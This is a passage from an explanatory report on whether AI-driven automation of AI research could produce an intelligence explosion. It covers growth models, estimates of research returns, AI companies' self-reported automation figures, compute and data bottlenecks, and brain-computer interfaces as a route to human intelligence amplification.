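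He gave no figures for these limits and did not show that brain enhancement meets his own premises. To meet them, an implant would have to come from an extendible method, so that better versions kept making their users more intelligent. Each gain in intelligence would also have to make users proportionately better at designing the next version.

### The case for a gradual start

Christiano expects AI progress to accelerate, but without a sharp starting point. His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. So somebody will have built an AI that is nearly as good before anyone builds one that surpasses human researchers at everything. The weaker system would already transform the economy and help researchers develop the stronger one.

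In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes even this scenario as much faster than any mainstream view.

Hanson defended gradual change in the 2008 debate. He expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than uploading, so that part of his case looks less relevant. Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others that do not depend on uploading.

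Yudkowsky's pile example is a partial answer to both of them. The multiplication factor rose gradually as the team added layers, but the pile behaved very differently once the factor passed one. Similarly, gradual improvement in AI systems doesn't rule out a sharp change in how strongly those improvements feed back into further progress. The disagreement is largely about how useful AI will be just below the threshold. A pile just short of criticality is of little use, whereas Christiano expects AI just short of replacing researchers to be enormously valuable. The evidence on this point favours Christiano, since AI systems that cannot run a whole research programme already do useful parts of one. Such systems could still contribute to a feedback loop that later crosses the threshold.

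### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. He argues that intelligence depends on its environment, so a more powerful mind doesn't become proportionally more capable if its surroundings stay the same. Field and colleagues list him among critics who expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent AI from rapidly surpassing human understanding and control.

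Hastings-Woodhouse describes a closely related objection. No single person has ever created anything more intelligent than a person, and no single AI could create anything more intelligent than itself either. Creating superintelligence would take a whole civilisation, with its books, mathematics and scientific method.

In reply, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the board game Go. People refined their play over many generations, but a program from the AI company DeepMind reached superhuman strength in days by playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without the inherited knowledge that people needed. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Experiments in AI research take longer, and their results are often harder to judge.

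A better reply is that the AI need not work alone. Training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, so a company that had trained an automated researcher could run many copies of it. These copies could use the same books, tools and earlier results as human researchers. Chollet's point about the environment is therefore a stronger objection to one isolated genius than to a large automated workforce, though the workforce would still have to wait for experiments and new hardware.

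His appeal to diminishing returns needs a number to settle the matter, since the growth models already allow for ideas getting harder to find.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates such numbers without assuming that AI does all the research. Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. *Efficiency* is how much research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency because, in the model, one excellent piece of work equals a larger amount of adequate work.

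The standard growth model doesn't divide research into different tasks, so it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the new model, research consists of many different tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

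Making AI more efficient is not enough by itself if people still have to do some of the research. Suppose research consists of ten equally demanding tasks, all needed in fixed proportions, and a hundred people do the work, ten on each task. If AI takes over nine of the tasks, all hundred people can work on the tenth, so research can speed up by at most ten times. Making the AI more efficient at its nine tasks would not raise that limit.

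Capable AI is not enough either, because computing power limits how much work it can do. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and its computers can do the work of 1,000 more. The total cannot exceed the work of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do, because automating more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly.

In the model, capability and efficiency both depend on the overall level of AI technology, A:

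Share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

Efficiency = c × A^η

When A rises by 1 per cent, the human-only share shrinks by about μ per cent and efficiency rises by about η per cent. The constant c only sets the scale. Jones's equation still governs how research increases A, with λ for duplicated effort and β for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli derives two measures of returns:

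Efficiency returns = λη / β

Capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The number σ, which lies between zero and one, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage elsewhere. When σ is zero, extra work doesn't help, as in the example with ten tasks. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so they correspond to r in the standard model. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling that human-only tasks impose doubles for the same increase in effort.

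Efficiency returns and capability returns must both exceed one for self-sustaining acceleration, which is Tadepalli's standard for a software intelligence explosion. The lower of the two determines the long-run outcome, so if efficiency returns were 2 and capability returns were 0.8, progress would eventually slow down.

An explosion does not require full automation, which never happens in this model. The human-only share might fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5 without ever reaching zero. With each halving, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and the ceiling at least doubles. Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly the share falls compared with how quickly research gets harder, so no particular percentage of automation starts one. This result relies on μ staying constant. If the last few per cent of tasks were much harder to automate than the rest, capability returns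 could fall below one after years above it.

### How close the estimates are to one

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency appears to have doubled about 1.33 times a year, and staff numbers at leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli relies on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on how long people took on METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for people.

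Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of this progress to better software, because part of it comes from growth in computing power for training. This gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of research effort divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research about elevenfold.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from their plausible ranges:

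| Measure | Central estimate | Median of the draws | 95 per cent interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 per cent |

An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on noisy historical data. A firmer result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

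The central figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models has half the weight because it is closest to the quantity used in the model. Used alone, it would put efficiency returns at about 1.36. The lowest estimate, which excludes improvements that work best at large scale, would put them at about 0.1. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than learning all the other inputs together.

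The capability estimate looks safer but also rests on weak evidence. The figure of 60 per cent per doubling comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Capability returns would be about 1.4 if Tadepalli had used all 27 tasks longer than one hour, and about 1.3 if extra work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another. With both changes, they would fall to roughly 0.5. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

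The model includes the computing power used to run AI researchers but not the computing power used for experiments or for training new AI models, so it cannot show whether a shortage for either purpose would prevent an explosion. Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. If an AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency on one task. Tadepalli also says fully automated research would need a different model.

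The threshold at one is mathematically sharp, but AI progress might look much the same on either side of it for some time. Each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated effort, would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 per cent if returns were 1.07, and lower it by less than 1 per cent if they were 0.99.

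## How close are today's AI systems?

AI systems already help to build better AI systems, so the feedback loop exists. Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement adds to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that each step on one scale of AI capability adds about 9 per cent, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 15 per cent. They call the calculation very rough, and its most important number comes from an AI company's survey of its own staff.

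### Where the 15 per cent comes from

The scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI models. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. According to the calculation, Anthropic would reach self-sustaining acceleration if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

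This figure depends on two historical trends. One is that scores on the index have risen by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used for training grew by a factor of about 2.7 (e). Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so one extra point requires about 15 per cent more efficiency (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

From the other trend, they estimate the returns to research effort at one. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so research effort has had to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. Tadepalli's estimate from similar data was 1.07. If an extra point takes 15 per cent more efficiency, it has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Otherwise progress will slow once companies stop adding people and chips.

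To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made software engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point.

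### How fragile the comparison is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. These surveys measure how much faster people do their own work, but research effort also includes computing power for experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs, as in one estimate of the cost of training leading models, a 9 per cent gain in their productivity raises total research effort by about 3 per cent.

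The 9 per cent figure could be too low because it is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If AI had only doubled productivity before the last five points, and then doubled it again over those five, the recent gain would be about 15 per cent per point, right at the threshold, although the average would still be 9 per cent.

The threshold is uncertain too. The next table shows the threshold under several published estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, assuming research effort still triples each year. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

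| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research effort | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the value in the calculation | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
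| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would already be over the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff how productive they feel. Older data imply that making a model one point better adds as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the increase in total research effort. Even at 30 per cent, about half of research spending would have to go on running AI researchers for the gain to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, but spending on AI researchers is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The share may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute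 devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Most of these corrections lower the estimated gain, so AI has probably been below the threshold on average since early 2025. The evidence is much less informative about the newest models, which Chan and colleagues think are probably approaching the threshold.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI models can now reliably reproduce the results of published papers and complete some tasks that take people many hours. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies, and nearly all of that evidence is self-reported.

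Anthropic considers whether AI has doubled the speed of its research. Its August 2026 Risk Report described research as significantly faster because of AI, but the company did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026).

Anthropic has also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes this. If the observed gain is fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies that research staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood guesses that five times as fast would be enough, and the author understood that a model from the AI Futures Project, a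 forecasting group, implies about eight. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of research work, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and about 80 per cent on Redwood's.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's research AI carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research had reached AL4, more than 90 per cent involved at least collaboration between AI and people, and none had reached AL5.

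Mint puts the starting share at under 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives 1 per cent in March. Either way, the share grew enormously in about half a year. But the index measures who does the work, and progress might not speed up much if people remain the slowest part of the process.

Anthropic, for example, says that AI's share of its approved code rose from the low single digits of per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, and that its engineers now merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Human review of this code has since become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

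OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures the work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but doesn't expect overall progress to increase as fast as measures such as the amount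 of code or the number of experiments.

### Checks from outside the companies

METR tested how much research progress additional spending on AI agents can buy by having agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model with public code. Cunningham and colleagues report that human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in speed. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI and processors, possibly because they had used up the easy improvements. If this pattern is typical, a company could run many more agents without getting much more research from them. However, the agents' result comes from a single run, and better models might find improvements that these agents missed.

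Tests of other research skills have had mixed results. An automated system has produced ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But Chan and colleagues add that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of attempts at autonomous research that found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

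Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. An outside review by METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the evidence is too patchy and too dependent on voluntary disclosures to forecast where automation will lead. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

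### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems did all the research, and first estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In research tests lasting up to eight hours, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models.

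That many researchers could keep accelerating progress only if the returns to research effort, r, were above one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals, which each have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the models are right, were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above one.

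Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. The 17 months begin when AI takes over all the research, and the calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress.

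The value of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, progress should at most double in speed. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how long the tenfold speed-up takes depends on λ and β separately. With r unchanged, it would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if λ were 0.5.

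The model also predicts that efficiency will become infinite about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Economists have tested equations like the model's mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

Chan and colleagues identify several reasons why the estimates of r themselves could be wrong:

- Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger training runs. This would make the estimates too high.
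- Most estimates leave out progress after pretraining, including better ways for models to use tools. This could make them too low.
- A more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which would also raise the true value.
- Ho and Whitfill counted the authors of published papers as a measure of research labour. This could bias the results either way, depending on which neighbouring fields they should have included.

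The data also measure how efficiently models are trained, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. If the true r is one, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, full automation would put progress exactly at the threshold between slowing down and speeding up.

### Could a shortage of computing power prevent it?

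Automated AI researchers would need computing power to test ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models. If the number of chips stayed the same, millions of automated researchers might have to wait for chips most of the time.

How serious this would be depends on how well extra thought can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists often use a formula like this one, here with equal weights:

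Research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour, K is the computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose both start at one and only L grows. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero, and output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −1, even unlimited researchers could only double the pace. With ρ at −0.2 the limit is 32 times the starting pace, and at −0.1 it is about a thousand times.

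*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses −0.2 as an example. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. A ceiling like this would keep progress from accelerating forever, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, because at 30 times the present pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

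A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that the ratio of research labour to computing power has already changed by several orders of magnitude. The commenter argued that if the formula were right, one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck by now, and neither has. The post's author found this persuasive and concluded that ρ should be closer to zero than −0.2, but thought the objection was weaker if research is limited by the number of experiments nearly as large as the leading training runs. Such experiments need more computing power as models get larger, so a company may be able to run only a few even when its total computing power has grown enormously.

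Eth and Davidson reply to the general objection by arguing that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. This reply works if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the compute freed up by better algorithms also goes into larger runs, and the number of useful experiments doesn't increase. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that, in that case, software alone could not cause an explosion. They note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do this better.

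A related concern is that some algorithms help only when developers have enough computing power to use them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms would stop improving AI until developers had more chips. But developers may have found so many such algorithms because they expected to keep buying chips. If their supply were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs.

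In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its most capable class of models, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to that class in one part of its training work fell by 59 per cent. OpenAI reports that work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had worthwhile experiments waiting, though it doesn't show how much faster progress would be if they could run them all.

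### Data, difficult tasks and waiting

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much AI research is suitable for this, since an AI system can change training code and measure whether it runs faster. Biology is harder because the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

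Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could rapidly get better at tasks with clear scores, including improving its own algorithms, but remain much less useful elsewhere. Even within AI research, the gains might come in spurts. For example, if the software that runs on AI chips is already at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, automated effort can at most double that efficiency.

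People might also have to do some research tasks for a long time. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can still happen if automation advances quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks would be hardest to automate. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far this can go.

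### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues held their interviews in 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI reported most of the results described above. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven of the 25 interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Sixteen expressed some technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

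The difference between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unpublished progress, but their employers have commercial reasons to promote it, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited took part, so the sample was also not random.

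Forecasts vary too. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, extrapolate from METR's time horizons and suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Their extrapolation assumes that a trend measured on well-defined tasks will continue and also apply to real research.

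Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One company researcher said AI would need to reach a "bootstrapping level" at which it could judge and rank its own answers, after which human time would no longer be a major constraint.

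AI systems have made some progress on this since the interviews. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Anthropic's 2025 models. But people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In August 2026, high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's research agents produced.

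## How is a brain-computer interface supposed to make people intelligent enough?

Supporters of brain-computer interfaces want to make people themselves more capable, by connecting their brains to computers or to one another. They make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Interfaces will help people, by restoring lost abilities or making technology easier to use.
- Interfaces will let people keep pace with AI as it surpasses them.
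- Interfaces could let people start an intelligence explosion before anyone builds advanced AI.

Success with patients supports the claim that interfaces help people, but it is weak evidence for the other claims. In 2016 a team at the Swiss university EPFL enabled a paralysed monkey to walk, using a device that translated activity in its cortex (the brain's outer layer) into commands for the nerves of its leg. According to MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), the breakthrough came from machine-learning software that decoded the activity in real time. The device restored an ability the monkey had lost but did not make it more intelligent.

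### Vinge's case for starting with the brain

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. An implant designer can leave the brain to do what it does well and add only what it lacks, whereas an AI developer has to work out what human intelligence consists of and then build all of it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

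He also found a possible precedent in biology. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to a more primitive form of life based on growing crystals, and eventually replaced it. Similarly, machine intelligence might begin as an addition to human intelligence.

Vinge's argument was stronger in 1993 than it is now, because developers have since built AI systems that write, program and prove theorems without first working out how the brain does these things. The argument also doesn't explain how a computer and a brain would combine. Supporters of interfaces have proposed several mechanisms, which differ greatly in the hardware and neuroscience they require.

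### Faster output and input

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, thinks people exchange information with computers far too slowly. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on a fan site, quotes his 2024 estimate that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.) That is fewer than 86,400 bits a day, which a million-bit-per-second connection could carry in under a tenth of a second. Musk expects AI systems to communicate at trillions of bits per second. Fortune (2024) reports his remark that an AI would find waiting for a person "like talking to a tree".

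The daily average includes the hours when people sleep, listen or have nothing to say, so it understates how fast they can communicate when they need to. Even so, Musk predicted in an August 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, that many more electrodes and better signal processing would raise Neuralink's output to 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

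Extra electrodes in the same place might not be enough. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains that surgeons put an implant in the area that controls movement to let a patient move a cursor, and in the speech area to restore speech. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to move a cursor, but a device for conveying ideas in general would have to record from many areas at once, because thoughts involve areas all over the brain. Aleph is developing an alternative to electrodes, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising their limits.

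People can imagine a picture much more easily than they can describe it in words, and faster output from the brain could let them share it directly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, the AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy suggests that a sensor could pick up a rough version of the imagined picture from the visual cortex. An AI system would turn it into a clear image, the user would correct it by thinking, and after a second or so the finished picture would go to someone else. The AI would supply most of the detail, so the device could seem to read far more from the brain than it did.

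Input is harder because the brain has to make sense of the signals it receives. Vinge thought a slow link might not need precisely placed electrodes, since people are good at learning to use unfamiliar signals. But a fast link through the optic nerve would require detailed knowledge of how the visual system is organised. He was certain that inserting a dense grid of receivers into a fully formed brain would not give it a fast channel beyond those it already has. He suggested having the grid in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and trying this first in animals. If the grid worked only when installed that early, nobody already born could benefit.

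Even a very fast link might not improve the user's thinking. A participant in the online discussion *We have to Upgrade* argued that the speed of thought limits people more than the speed of communication does.

### Added memory and calculation

A computer could make up for some weaknesses of human memory. Jim Rutt, the host of The Jim Rutt Show, notes that people can hold only about four to six items in mind at once and that recalling a memory can alter it. McConaghy proposes a silicon co-processor, a computer connected so closely to the brain that the two work together.

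Suppose an engineer with such a device needs the result of a long calculation. The device has to recognise the request from her brain activity, the computer has to work out the answer, and the answer has to get back to her. The simplest way to return it is to show it on a pair of glasses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described something similar. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want the device to be "read-only". A read-only device wouldn't have to write to the brain, but it would mainly save the time it takes to type or speak a question. The engineer would still have to read and understand the answer.

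To make the computer's memory feel like her own, the device would have to put the answer directly into her brain, but neuroscientists don't know how to write a new fact into a human brain. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes biological memory as distributed among synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A new fact would therefore have to involve many connections at once, and they would have to link it to what she already knew. Otherwise she might be able to repeat the answer but not use it to solve a problem.

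### An AI system as another layer of the brain

A more ambitious design would have the computer take part in thinking as it happens, instead of answering separate questions. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports Musk's view that phones and computers already form a "digital tertiary layer" on top of people's cognition. An implant would connect that layer more closely to the brain. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) paraphrases a suggestion by the science-fiction writer David Brin that the computer would act as a "neo-neocortex" and supply as much processing power as necessary, while the biological brain would supply desires and goals.

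Sotala and Valpola call such a layer an *exocortex*, an artificial extension that communicates with the brain as seamlessly as parts of the brain communicate with one another. Their proposal assumes that nearly all of the cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, that scientists already understand this algorithm fairly well, and that it can transfer information from one area to another. An exocortex running the same algorithm could then gradually take over some of the brain's work.

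Sotala and Valpola support the idea of a common algorithm with experiments in which brains adapted to new kinds of signal:

- When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of young animals, the area developed representations of what the animals saw.
- Mice with an added gene for a light-sensitive pigment developed colour vision more like that of primates.
- People who received images as patterns of stimulation on the tongue began to experience them as a kind of sight.
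- Rats with electrodes in both the movement and visual areas learned to control the output of one by using feedback to the other.

The rat experiment is the closest to an exocortex, because the device both read from the brain and wrote to it. But an exocortex would also have to share the brain's attention. According to the theory Sotala and Valpola use, possible interpretations of a scene compete within each area of the cortex, and support from other areas helps decide which one wins. As a result, most areas end up dealing with the same thing. An exocortex would have to give and receive this support constantly, or it would remain a separate device that the person consulted.

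These experiments show that brains can learn to use new signals, but none of them made an animal better at reasoning. Adult brains are also less adaptable than young ones. An adult who loses the brain area responsible for colour vision may never see colour again, whereas a young child probably would. Sotala and Valpola suggest adding new areas to the exocortex as the person gets older, so that some part of the combined brain could always learn new tasks.

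*Research direction*, an online proposal whose authors say they are not neuroscientists, describes a method that would not require understanding the cortical algorithm. Electrodes would connect the brain to an artificial neural network, which developers would train to predict brain activity and write it back to the brain. The proposal presents this as a possible way to move a mind gradually into a computer. But a network that only predicted what the brain was about to do would reproduce the person's existing abilities. To make the person more intelligent, it would have to learn to do something better than the brain does.

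It also matters how capable the added AI is. If it helps only a little, the person still has to do the difficult thinking. If it can do research better than a person, it might not need the person, and the resulting explosion would have started with advanced AI.

### Several brains joined together

Brain-computer interfaces could also connect brains to one another. Sotala and Valpola imagine linking an economist's brain to a physicist's. In their example, a problem in economics resembles one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects well would notice. In conversation, the physicist would have to know which parts of physics were worth explaining. If their brains shared knowledge directly, they might notice the resemblance themselves.

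Researchers whose brains were joined could also avoid repeating each other's work, and better coordination could raise Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort. So joining brains might speed up research even if no individual became more intelligent.

Sotala and Valpola think that joining two brains would probably take at least millions of links. The two halves of a human brain are connected by between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres. A device they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes, and reaching one million would take about 10,000 times as many. They regard the remaining work as scaling up and improving existing techniques, though they acknowledge that they pass over many practical details. A particular difficulty is that the two brains would have to learn what each other's signals mean, because two adults have spent decades organising their knowledge in different ways, whereas the halves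 of one brain develop together.

Connecting two brains directly could also merge two minds into one. When surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of a brain, the patient seems to end up with two separate minds. Sotala and Valpola infer that joining two brains would do the reverse and create one mind with a single focus of attention. The economist and the physicist would have access to everything either of them knew, but could consciously work on only one problem at a time. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to give each person an exocortex and connect those, so that people could share memories while continuing to think separately.

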